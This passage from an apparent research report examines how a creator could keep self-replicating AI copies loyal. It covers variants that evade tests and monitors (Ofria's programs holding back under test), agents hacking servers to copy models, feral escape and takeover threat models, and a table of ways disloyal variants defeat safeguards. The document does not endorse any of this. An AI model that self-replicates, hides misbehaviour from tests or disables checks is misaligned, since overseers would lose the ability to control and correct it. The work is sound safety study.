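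Forethought assumes that the testers will usually be at least as capable as the copy, so they can notice any flaw that would show the copy it is being tested. This assumption no longer holds when copies design more capable successors. Forethought hopes that many slightly weaker testers, with more computing time, could then check each of the successor's decisions. If the testers can't reproduce a situation, Forethought suggests supervising the copy as soon as that situation arises, or examining the copy's internal workings for signs that it would behave differently.

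Forethought considers it more likely than not that a rich and cautious institution could one day practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent. The experiments with language models don't confirm or refute this, because none of them combined regular resets with fresh judges and supervisors. If an institution still could not tell whether an argument had corrupted its copies, it could keep copies from encountering that argument, or at the extreme stop all philosophical inquiry. It would then also miss any good reasons to revise the original goal.

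## Keeping disloyal variants from spreading

Tests and resets catch most copies that have drifted, but in a large population a few will get past them. The harm those few do depends on how fast they reproduce. Suppose each machine spends 9% of its time and materials on work for its creator, and one machine stops doing that work. It can build about 10% more copies than its neighbours, and any copies that inherit the fault can do the same.

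Let *s* be the fraction by which disloyal copies reproduce faster than loyal ones. The odds, meaning the number of disloyal copies for each loyal one, then grow by the same factor in every generation:

odds after *n* generations = starting odds × (1 + *s*)^*n*.

If one copy in a million is disloyal at the start, and disloyal copies have a reproductive advantage *s* of 1%, they reach half the population after about 1,390 generations. When *s* is 10%, they take about 145. The change is easy to miss at first because, even with a 10% advantage, disloyal copies need about 97 generations to reach 1% of the population. They then need about as many again to reach 99%.

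The formula assumes that disloyal copies pass the fault to all their offspring, that their advantage stays the same and that nobody hunts them down. If metal is plentiful, loyal copies keep multiplying even after they become a minority, but if both kinds mine the same few asteroids, each extra disloyal machine takes the place of a loyal one.

A single disloyal copy may also die out by chance. If the population stays the same size and the number of offspring varies at random, one copy with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line. But a population of a million copies with a failure rate of one in a million produces about one new disloyal copy per generation, so the creator should expect one to take hold after about 50 generations.

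With that failure rate, a small difference in reproduction has a large effect over 1,000 generations.

| How fast disloyal copies reproduce | Disloyal share after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 1% slower than loyal ones | 0.01% |
| Equally fast | 0.1% |
| 1% faster | 68% |
| 10% faster | Practically all |

### Parasites and escapees

Replicators built by people have already produced parasitic variants. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. He started it with a program of 80 instructions. Mutation soon produced a 45-instruction parasite that had lost its own copying instructions and ran its neighbours' instead. It had less to copy, so it reproduced faster. Programs that resisted the parasites then evolved, followed by programs that took processing time from the parasites.

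In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) points out that such programs ran safely inside a sealed environment. They also had no task to be loyal to. Tierra is good evidence that cheating arises easily when nobody chooses which programs reproduce, but it can't show how long a loyal population would last.

Another experiment is closer to the creator's problem because the experimenter was trying to enforce a rule. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' stories by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes how Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, his software ran it alone in a test environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent.

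Reproduction sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment by its input data and hold back there. Ofria then gave the test the same kind of random data as the main environment, but the programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed by luck. He finally succeeded by measuring reproduction in the main environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors. Programs that happened to hold back in the test had survived without any understanding that they were being tested.

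Researchers have measured how often engineered bacteria escape control. Some of these bacteria contain a *kill switch*, a set of genes that poisons the cell under chosen conditions. Any mutation that breaks the poison gene lets the cell survive those conditions. A switch that leaks a little poison also slows growth, so cells with broken switches can spread even before anyone triggers it. In 2017 Finn Stirling and colleagues screened many designs for stability and found two that lasted at least 140 generations in the laboratory. One kills bacteria in the cold, and after ten days in the guts of mice, fewer than one cell in 100,000 had escaped it.

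Daniel Mandell and colleagues (2015) redesigned several enzymes that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to live, so that the enzymes work only if they contain an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. The bacteria die without it. The researchers grew about a trillion cells, and after two weeks none had become able to survive without the amino acid.

A mutation can disable a kill switch just by breaking it, and most random changes break things, whereas a cell that depends on an artificial nutrient has to repair several enzymes at once to escape. A creator can copy the second method by making obedience part of something the machine needs, rather than adding a separate brake that the machine runs better without. But a single bacterium can produce a trillion descendants in about 40 doublings, so even the result for nutrient dependence covers fewer generations than a thousand-generation programme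 would need.

### How bodies restrain their cells

A human body contains some 30 trillion cells, all descended from one. Cells that stop cooperating and divide freely have a large advantage over their neighbours, and the body has several defences against them. Only eggs and sperm can have descendants that outlive the body. In the other cells, the caps on the chromosomes shorten with each division, so human cells in a dish usually stop after 40 to 60 divisions. Damaged cells can destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many of those that don't.

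Cancer cells get past these defences one at a time. Roughly 85% to 90% of tumours switch on an enzyme that rebuilds the chromosome caps. About half have a mutation in *p53*, a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them self-destruct. Many also carry molecules that switch off an immune attack. Each change lets a cell leave more descendants, so selection inside the body favours it.

Cancer usually dies with its host, but some tumours spread to new hosts. One passes between dogs when they mate, and it descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. A body's layered defences can keep trillions of copies of a cell working together for decades, but a lineage that escapes all of them can outlive the body it came from.

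### Controlled breeding and feral evolution

In *controlled breeding*, the creator decides which variants reproduce, whereas in *feral evolution*, descendants reproduce without the creator's permission and the environment determines which variants spread. Researchers disagree about how easily AI systems could pass from controlled breeding to feral evolution, and any creator of self-replicating machines faces the same question.

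Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development already meets Lewontin's three conditions. There are many AI systems, they differ, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Because companies and armies compete, he expects the systems that spread to be selfish, meaning that they act in ways that help them persist and gain influence at other people's expense. For example, a system that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it.

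Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only minimum requirements, and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian population, variations are small and offspring inherit only from their parents. Engineers replace whole designs at once, borrow improvements from unrelated systems, and have some idea of what a change will do. AI systems are therefore most comparable to domestic animals, which breeders could select for docility. If customers want obedient AI systems, fierce competition between companies may produce more obedience. Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

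In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made much the same distinction in *PNAS*, but had far less confidence in the breeder. They argue that any imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they conclude that people must keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

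#### Does imperfect control defeat itself?

Suppose the creator's police destroy a share *d* of disloyal copies in each generation before they reproduce. The odds then grow by a factor of (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*), and disloyal copies die away if

*d* > *s*/(1 + *s*).

If disloyal copies reproduce 10% faster, the police need to catch only about 9% of them. Even if they reproduce twice as fast, catching a little over half is enough. Imperfect control can therefore work very well if all variants are equally easy to catch.

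Now suppose the police catch half of the ordinary disloyal copies but only 1% of a rare variant that hides well. With a 10% advantage in reproduction, the ordinary ones shrink by 45% per generation, while the hidden variant's odds grow by almost 9%. Starting at one in a billion, the hidden variant makes up half the population after about 243 generations. Müller and colleagues fear this process.

However, policing also leaves fewer disloyal copies that could turn into the hidden variant. In the earlier example of 100 billion copies and one failure in a million, about 50 million copies end up disloyal if nobody intervenes. If one in a million of those is good at hiding, the expected number of hidden copies is 50. If the police destroy every other disloyal copy before it reproduces, only the 100,000 original failures can produce a hidden one, and the expected number falls to 0.1.

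Imperfect control may last a long time if evasion arises only by chance, but it is much less reliable against copies that can work out how to hide. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports one way this might happen, according to Müller and colleagues: a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and then find code that provides them.

#### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

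Müller and colleagues also think animal breeding is a misleading comparison. Farmers selected cows for milk, which has no effect on a cow's ability to escape, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may help the systems deceive them.

Boudry argues that decades of selection have made chess computers far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. He thinks an AI would desire dominance only if its designers or thousands of generations of blind selection gave it that desire. The chess example offers limited support because a chess program only chooses moves on a board, a skill it can't use against its operators. An AI agent that writes software and runs other machines has skills that would help it escape if it had a reason to, though Boudry is right that ability alone wouldn't give it one.

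Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about whether selection by many uncoordinated people still counts as breeding. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues compare the result to an ecosystem, while Boudry compares it to the breeding of dogs and medieval crops, which thousands of people selected for different purposes without a central plan. Criminals may breed AI systems for attacks, but in his view those systems still serve human purposes. That distinction matters less to the original creator, who has lost control of the copies whether they serve a criminal or nobody.

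#### Would anyone notice?

Boudry thinks selection currently works against deceptive AI systems, because companies retrain models that appear to deceive people. In July 2026, *PNAS* published a short version of his argument with a reply from Müller and colleagues. They argued that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

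Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that deception in biology helps genes spread, whereas fooling anyone doesn't affect whether a language model gets copied. This seems right for most conversations, but less so for safety tests. If a company keeps the models that pass and retrains those that fail, a model's behaviour in the test affects which version gets copied. Ofria's programs evolved to behave well in tests under this kind of selection, without any motive to deceive. They had many more generations than AI models have had, so the comparison shows only that AI models could evolve the same behaviour.

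#### What happens after an escape?

Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AI systems hunt the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, but concedes that early humans wiped out several large species.

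Müller and colleagues are more pessimistic because AI systems and people use some of the same resources. An efficient replicator would sooner or later divert resources people need to live. It would not have to be smarter than people to do this; the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

Boudry's arms race could be acceptable to a creator who only wants most lineages to stay loyal, but a creator who can't tolerate a single disloyal line would already have failed. Descendants of a loyal copy might at least start out harmless. A reader of Boudry's essay remarks that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred to be friendly. But inherited traits like this last only as long as selection doesn't act against them.

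Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can cause harm too, citing opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil fuels. But he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He and Müller's group mainly disagree about how near the danger is.

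### Can AI systems already replicate unaided?

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a server, copy a language model onto it and start the copy. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. The Claude agents couldn't reach their own weights, so they copied an openly available model. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, copied itself in 33% of attempts.

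In a longer test, the researchers gave that model a single instruction and then left it alone. It copied itself to another server, and the first two copies each did the same. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, the copies had reached three new servers in different countries.

The test was much easier than the real world. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and the agents knew where to find it. The servers also had the expensive processors that a model of this size needs. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle.

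The copies had the same weights and instructions as their parents, so the test demonstrated replication but not evolution. The results do suggest that selection might act against refusing harmful requests, a habit that is useful to the creator. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, refused to start in 77 of 124 runs. A variant that never refused but was otherwise identical would make about 2.6 times as many copies. If the copies reproduced on their own and inherited this difference, the variant would go from one in a million to half the population in about 14 generations.

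It is less clear whether AI systems would try to replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although its measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. Müller and colleagues emphasise results like this one. Both findings can be correct, since the attempts seem to depend heavily on the situation researchers create.

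In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that replicators might soon not need powerful servers. They tested whether small models could run on cheap devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, while the larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. The tests left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

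Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. They expect a population of self-replicating copies to double every few days, which is slow for a computer worm. But at one doubling every three days, a single copy would have about a million descendants in two months if nothing stopped it.

Copies are also hard to keep running outside a laboratory. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report, an agent renting a server usually needs a way to pay and sometimes has to prove its identity. Models have also struggled to keep their copies running for long periods. A population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before somebody shuts it down. No published test has measured this rate on the open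 internet.

#### What would settle the dispute

Replication is only one of the conditions for evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for five properties:

- They can start new copies of themselves without a person's help.
- Changes to their instructions, memory, tools or code persist in later copies.
- Something produces variation, such as retraining or self-modification.
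- Some variants do better than others, for example by earning rewards or evading controls.
- They can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots.

Each of these properties already exists to some degree, but in different AI systems. Müller and colleagues' warning would be much more convincing if one system had all five outside a laboratory, especially if a variant spread because it was harder to shut down. Boudry's position would gain support if developers kept releasing more capable agents for years and people still decided which versions survived. A lack of known escapes would be weaker evidence for this position if nobody was looking for them.

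### Permits, sterile workers and other remedies

A creator can control which machines reproduce by requiring a permit for every new one. Müller and colleagues propose restricting the replication of AI systems in this way. Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would also have developers sign each variant so that the developers can revoke it later.

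A disloyal machine can get round permits by building its own factory, which gives it an extra advantage over loyal machines that wait for approval. If the creator uses a test to decide which machines get permits, it selects for machines that pass the test, whether or not they are loyal. Rana and Singh's proposal to keep records of each lineage would help here, because the creator could compare a machine's behaviour at work with that of its ancestors, as Ofria eventually did.

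#### Workers that can't reproduce

The creator can limit reproduction to a few breeders that build all the workers. Workers don't reproduce, so a fault in one isn't passed on. If every machine builds two others, it takes 20 generations to make a million, and if one copy in a million fails, about 20 machines in the last generation are disloyal. If one breeder builds the million workers directly, the creator should expect one disloyal worker at the same failure rate. The breeders still need very careful checking, since a fault in one affects everything it builds.

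Honeybees use sterility and policing. Workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and other workers eat most of these eggs. In the Cape honeybee of South Africa, workers can also produce daughters without mating. Around 1990, after beekeepers had moved Cape bees into the range of another subspecies, the descendants of a single Cape worker began to invade that subspecies' colonies. These invaders do little work and lay eggs that escape policing, so the colony collapses and they move to another.

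A worker that only has orders not to reproduce could stop obeying them, so it's safer to build workers without the equipment to make others. That is practical for a mining robot but hard for software, because a running program contains everything another copy needs. The creator would have to keep the program on hardware that prevents anyone from reading out its code.

#### Limits on generations

Each machine can carry a counter that drops by one in its offspring and stops reproduction at zero. With a limit of 20 generations and two offspring each, one machine and its descendants can number at most about 2.1 million. The counter works without supervision, much like the shortening caps on chromosomes.

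As with those caps, any variant that breaks the counter gains an enormous advantage, because it has all the remaining resources to itself once the loyal machines reach their limit and stop. Using several counters makes such a variant less likely. If each of three counters fails independently once in a million copies, all three fail together once in 10¹⁸. The creator can also start new lines from the tested original before the old ones run out, so that loyal machines always remain to compete.

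#### Policing

Policing works best when disloyal copies have only a small advantage, because the police need to catch just enough of them to cancel that advantage. It is the only remedy that removes disloyal copies already at large, and it can be combined with the others. But the police have to recognise disloyalty, and if they are copies of the machines they watch, the same fault may affect both. Police of a separate design are less likely to fail in the same way, though the creator must then keep two designs loyal.

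#### Making loyalty free

These remedies all counter an advantage that disloyal copies already have, but the creator can also try to remove that advantage. If a probe has to survey an asteroid anyway to find metal for its offspring, it saves very little by not sending the survey home. The creator could go further and withhold an essential part that the machines can't make, such as a computer chip, from any machine that hasn't done its work. A machine that stopped doing its work would then leave no offspring, just as Mandell's bacteria die without their artificial nutrient.

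Disloyal copies can be kept rare even if they do only slightly worse than loyal ones. With a failure rate of one in a million, making them reproduce just 1% slower keeps them at about one in 10,000 indefinitely. But the machines may learn to make the chip they need. Bacteria would need an extremely improbable set of mutations to live without their nutrient, whereas for a machine that can do research, making the chip might be an ordinary engineering problem.

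| Remedy | What it prevents | How a disloyal variant gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for each new machine | Reproduction that the creator hasn't approved | Builds a factory that doesn't check permits |
| Sterile workers | Inheritance of a worker's faults | Regains the ability to reproduce |
| Generation limit | Endless reproduction | Breaks or resets the counter |
| Policing | Growth of variants that the police can recognise | Hides, or corrupts the police |
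| Loyalty that costs nothing | Any advantage from being disloyal | Finds a substitute for what the creator supplies |

A creator could use several of these safeguards together, since another will usually stop a variant that evades one. But a machine that can rewrite its own software might disable a permit check, a counter and a built-in police program in a single edit. At least one safeguard should therefore depend on something the machine can't change or build.

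## What obedience costs in usefulness

If a creator supplies an essential chip only to loyal machines, those machines have to wait for deliveries, and an obedient factory stands idle when a shipment goes missing. Every safeguard makes a copy less useful in some such way, and a creator that adds enough of them may get a copy that stays loyal but rarely does useful work.

Resetting a system erases its experience, and Forethought accepts that an institution can't keep resetting every system and still act competently. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) expects copies that last no longer than a working day to do most of the work. They cost a half to a third as much as longer-lived copies, but lose the chance to learn from their tasks.

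Using machines as supervisors or duplicates leaves fewer for other work. If nine copies do the same job so that they can vote on the result, the creator gets only one result from the work of nine copies.

Asking permission takes time, and the delay is worse for a fast copy. Hanson expects a typical working emulation to run about 1,000 times as fast as a person. If a human creator took a minute to answer its question, it would wait almost 17 hours of its own time. The creator would have to leave most answers to supervisors that run as fast as the workers, and those supervisors must be loyal too.

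### A budget for one supervisor and a monthly reset

Suppose a creator has enough computers to run 100 copies, and each copy does one unit of work a month. The creator gives every worker its own supervisor, so only 50 copies work. The creator also resets the workers every month, and they then spend three days out of thirty catching up on their notes. They lose a tenth of their remaining time waiting for permission.

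| Safeguard added | Units of work per month |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One supervisor for each worker | 50 |
| Monthly reset | 45 |
| Waiting for permission | 40.5 |

These losses stay the same from year to year, but lost experience widens the gap between the two groups over time. If copies without resets get 1% better at their job every month, the unguarded group does 143 units a month after three years and 330 after ten, while the guarded group still does 40.5.

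Sharing one supervisor among ten workers would raise the guarded group's output to about 74 units. That may be realistic, since the supervisors Forethought has in mind spend much less time on a subject than the workers do. Letting the workers keep what they learn would help more. Suppose the creator tests each worker at the end of each month and saves the new version if it passes, preserving four fifths of the monthly improvement. After ten years the group would do 105 units a month, even with one supervisor per worker. But keeping these changes increases the risk of drift. Thorough tests also take a lot of resources, so Forethought suggests starting with less demanding ones and using the thorough ones only when a copy seems likely to be dangerous.

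A copy can't keep improving by 1% a month forever in any job. Once it has learned nearly everything there is to learn in a routine job, the creator can save that version, and later resets to it will erase little useful learning. Resets still erase a lot in research, where there is always more to learn.

### Forbidden lines of thought

An institution that keeps its copies away from corrupting arguments needs a way to recognise those arguments, and Forethought suggests using weak AI systems. If the institution stops all philosophical inquiry, even an incoherent goal can last, because nobody will discover the contradiction.

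Halting technological progress as well would keep the institution from facing dilemmas it didn't foresee, but this doesn't seem worthwhile, because Forethought doubts that purely technical progress would change an institution's values much.

Forethought thinks the main risk is being stranded on Earth, where plants, animals and other complex life will die out within one to two billion years as the sun changes. The sun will probably consume the planet within eight billion. An institution that stopped developing technology early could face disaster much sooner. Forethought cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. If the institution stopped while still at that level of risk, it would have about a 63% chance of such a disaster within a million years. Forethought expects a civilisation of machines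 that don't depend on sunlight to be far hardier, so a creator who plans to stop has good reason to build one first.

Halting philosophical reflection carries a different risk. Forethought thinks that all institutions that keep reflecting might eventually behave in much the same way, whatever goals they started with. If so, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different goals permanently, and Forethought hopes there would be few of them. The loss from forbidding a line of thought is also the hardest to estimate, because the creator never learns what the copies would have discovered.

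### Why a ruler might prefer a mediocre adviser

The safeguards discussed so far make the copy less useful as a side effect. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why a ruler might deliberately choose a less useful agent. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

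A ruler appoints a vizier, and a plotter invites the vizier to join a coup. The vizier can't be sure whether the plotter is strong enough to win, but a more competent vizier judges this more accurately. If he joins, he shares the rewards if the coup succeeds, but the ruler punishes him if it fails.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one plotter in five is strong. The vizier values his job at 1, a share in a successful coup at 2, and a failed coup, in which he would die, at 0. He should join only if he thinks the coup has a better than even chance of success.

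A mediocre vizier judges plotters correctly 60% of the time. Out of 100 plotters, he recognises 12 of the 20 strong ones and mistakes 32 of the 80 weak ones for strong. Only 27% of the 44 plotters who look strong to him really are, so he stays loyal. A vizier who is right 90% of the time recognises 18 strong plotters and mistakes eight weak ones for strong. Of the 26 who look strong to him, 69% really are, so he joins them, and the ruler falls to 18 of every 100 plots.

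A more secure ruler can safely appoint the better vizier. If only one plotter in 20 is strong, the 90% vizier is 32% confident that a plotter who looks strong really is, so he stays loyal too. Egorov and Sonin find that weak and vulnerable rulers are the most inclined to sacrifice competence. Such rulers can't easily solve the problem with incentives, because a reward depends on the ruler being willing to keep his promise, and a punishment depends on his surviving the coup. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls the work a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but not precise forecasts.

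The model assumes that the vizier wants something for himself. A copy whose only goal is to preserve the library has nothing to gain by joining a plot against it. Better judgement would help it spot and report plotters, so its creator should want it to be as competent as possible. The trade-off returns to the extent that the creator doubts its own design. If there is a 1% chance that the copy secretly wants something else, competence makes that possibility much more dangerous, because a capable traitor waits for the right moment and is less likely to be caught. Gehlbach has been working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the agent can try to take the principal's place, as a copy with the goal "that I own the workshop" would.

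The only skill that makes the vizier dangerous is judging whether betrayal will succeed. A creator might therefore keep a copy expert at mining or chemistry but leave it unsure whether any opportunity for betrayal is real. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to be especially loyal and reliable because they will suspect that they are in a simulation.

More capable AI systems showed no sign of being less trustworthy in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), which compared twelve leading models that ran simulated vending businesses and exchanged emails. The models that earned the most when working alone were as likely as the others to send misaligned emails, and they did not single out weaker models as targets. With only twelve models, though, a correlation would have to be strong to show up. The simulation also gave the models nothing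 like a chance to overthrow the person in charge.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) statistically separated models' alignment from their capability. Differences in capability accounted for 43% of the variation in alignment on one set of tasks and 50% on another. A component unrelated to capability accounted for a further 39% on both, though the evidence for it was weaker on the first set. A creator therefore can't infer a copy's alignment from its capability alone and has to measure alignment separately.

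### Work that force can't improve

Suppose the design has failed, and the copy works only because its creator could delete it. Economists have studied work done under threat in human slavery, which was a grave wrong and also profitable in some trades. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. Threats of pain can extract effort, but ordinary rewards are more effective when the work needs care.

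Part of the reason is that fear and anger raise a person's arousal, which helps with heavy physical work but not with mental tasks. Fenoaltea quotes an estimate, which historians have since disputed, that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. Careful work is also harder to supervise. An overseer can see at a glance whether a man is digging, but may not learn until next year that he pruned a vine badly.

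The division existed within a single workplace at the silver mines of colonial Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. Forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while free, skilled men cut it from the seam. In the Chocó region of Colombia, by contrast, many enslaved miners gained their freedom. Fenoaltea argues that this fits the model because they separated precious metal from river deposits, which takes more care than strength.

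The harm a careless or resentful worker can do also depends on what he handles. Fenoaltea estimates that an enslaved worker in the American South in 1860 used about $200 worth of buildings, animals, tools and other property he could damage, a quarter of the price of an average slave. Planting and improving a Roman vineyard cost about five times the price of the slave who tended it. Fenoaltea uses this difference to explain why closely supervised gangs were less efficient on Roman estates than on American plantations.

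Fenoaltea's theory doesn't apply to a copy whose design has worked. The workers in his theory would rather be somewhere else, so their masters can influence them only by rewarding or punishing what they do. A copy that wants the vines to thrive will prune them carefully without punishment or pay, whether or not anyone is watching, and has no reason to damage them in revenge.

But a creator that relies on threats will probably lose the careful work first. It can weigh the ore a reluctant copy digs up, but it can't easily tell whether the copy's research is honest and thorough. Research, design and judgement are most of what makes a learning copy more useful than an ordinary machine. Promising the copy some resources of its own might work better, but only if the copy believes the creator will keep the promise. Egorov and Sonin's rulers have the same difficulty getting their viziers to believe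 such promises.

### Enslaved emulations and ageing minds

Hanson thinks people could enslave emulations but would make little profit from it. Emulations are cheap to copy, so competition for jobs pushes almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running one. An owner who pays no wages still has to pay for the hardware.

Suppose the hardware costs $1 an hour and a free emulation earns $1.20. An owner who pays the emulation nothing still has to pay for the hardware, so he saves only 20 cents an hour, and one overseer for every five slaves would use up the savings. At the top of Hanson's range, where the wage is $4, slavery could still be profitable. The argument also matters less to a creator who wants a copy for its loyalty rather than to save on wages, since a free emulation can resign.

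Even a willing copy becomes less useful after long service. According to Hanson, brains and other complex adaptive systems become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. Large computer programs are an example, because each year of patches makes the next change harder. He estimates that after a few centuries of experience an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would accumulate three centuries of experience in less than four months.

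Resets help with this problem because the saved version doesn't age. A creator could save a worker at its most productive, which Hanson puts at 50 or more years of experienced life, and start every copy from there. But the saved version knows only the world it grew up in. As the world changes, each new copy needs a longer briefing. Eventually the creator does better to train a new mind and test its loyalty from the beginning.

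Inflexibility may also help the creator. Hanson expects older emulations to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more conscientious. If a mind's goals are tied to its other habits, whatever makes the habits hard to change might also protect the goals. A creator could then use old minds as supervisors and young ones to explore new problems, though nobody has tested whether artificial minds age this way.

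### What safety training costs language models

Researchers have measured how safety training affects language models' abilities. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the *alignment tax* as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a model with 32 billion weights that had learned to reason at length before answering. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies. One version of the training data used a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal, and the other used replies with long chains of reasoning. Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's accuracy in mathematics and science, leaving it worse than before it learned to reason. Training on the long replies reduced accuracy much less but removed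 only about half of the harmful answers.

Huang and colleagues noticed that the long replies lowered a different model's score on a science test by only one percentage point. A close relative of that model had originally generated the replies, so the researchers suspected that examples in a familiar style do less damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They had a model with 7 billion weights rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them.

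| Model and safety training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights, none | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| 32 billion weights, short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| 32 billion weights, long replies | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| 7 billion weights, none | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| 7 billion weights, short refusals | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| 7 billion weights, short refusals in its own words | 48.7% | 1.9% |

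Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. It helped much less with another set of examples, where accuracy rose only from 40.7% to 44.1%. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests it could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *ThinkSafe* (2026) likewise has models write their own safety examples and reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning.

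Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated the tax. Each step of training nudges all the weights at once, and mathematicians can treat the whole set of nudges as an arrow. Let *s* be the arrow that would improve safety fastest and *r* the one that would improve reasoning fastest. If they point partly in opposite directions, the method removes the part of *s* that works against *r*:

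*s*′ = *s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*

Suppose the model has only two weights, with *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−3, 4). Then *s*·*r* is −3, and the corrected arrow *s*′ is (0, 4). The correction stops the step from harming reasoning, but it also shortens the arrow from 5 to 4, so the model gets less safety training from that step. To limit this loss, Sun and colleagues choose reasoning problems that conflict with safety as little as possible.

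The researchers report better safety than earlier methods, with no loss of general reasoning, in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. The mathematical guarantee is exact only for vanishingly small steps. Some of the improvement may come from training the models on mathematics and programming alongside safety, which the two earlier experiments did not do.

Opinion has shifted along with these results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defined the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice and noted that existing remedies still left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable. The later view seems better, since the size of the loss varies so much with the training method.

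These figures show that changing a model's behaviour after it has acquired its abilities can damage those abilities, and that careful methods reduce the damage. They don't measure how much usefulness a model loses when it is made loyal, because these models only learned to refuse certain requests. In *Safety Tax*, for example, the ideal model would decline to tell its user a Spanish swear word.

A creator who designs a copy from the start might avoid much of the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic texts to the material from which a model first learns language, to shape its disposition before safety training. The effect on general abilities appeared marginal. This method is closer than refusal training to designing a copy's motives, though a tendency towards good behaviour is not the same as loyalty to a particular creator.

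A copy that improves itself may also lose some of its alignment. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes dividing the quality gained by the alignment drift that came with it. If one method of self-improvement gains 10 points with a drift of 0.1, its ratio is 100. A method that gains 30 points with a drift of 0.4 has a ratio of only 75, but a creator who can tolerate a drift of 0.5 should still prefer it because it gains more. The ratio is useful for comparing methods, but the creator also has to decide how much drift to accept.

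### Creators with rivals

How much usefulness a creator can give up for obedience depends on who else is building copies. Forethought assumes that its institutions dominate the world, so they can give up a great deal. They can spend years studying a single AI system and forbid less trustworthy systems that would compete with it. They can also stop at roughly human-level AI, which is easier to supervise than more capable AI.

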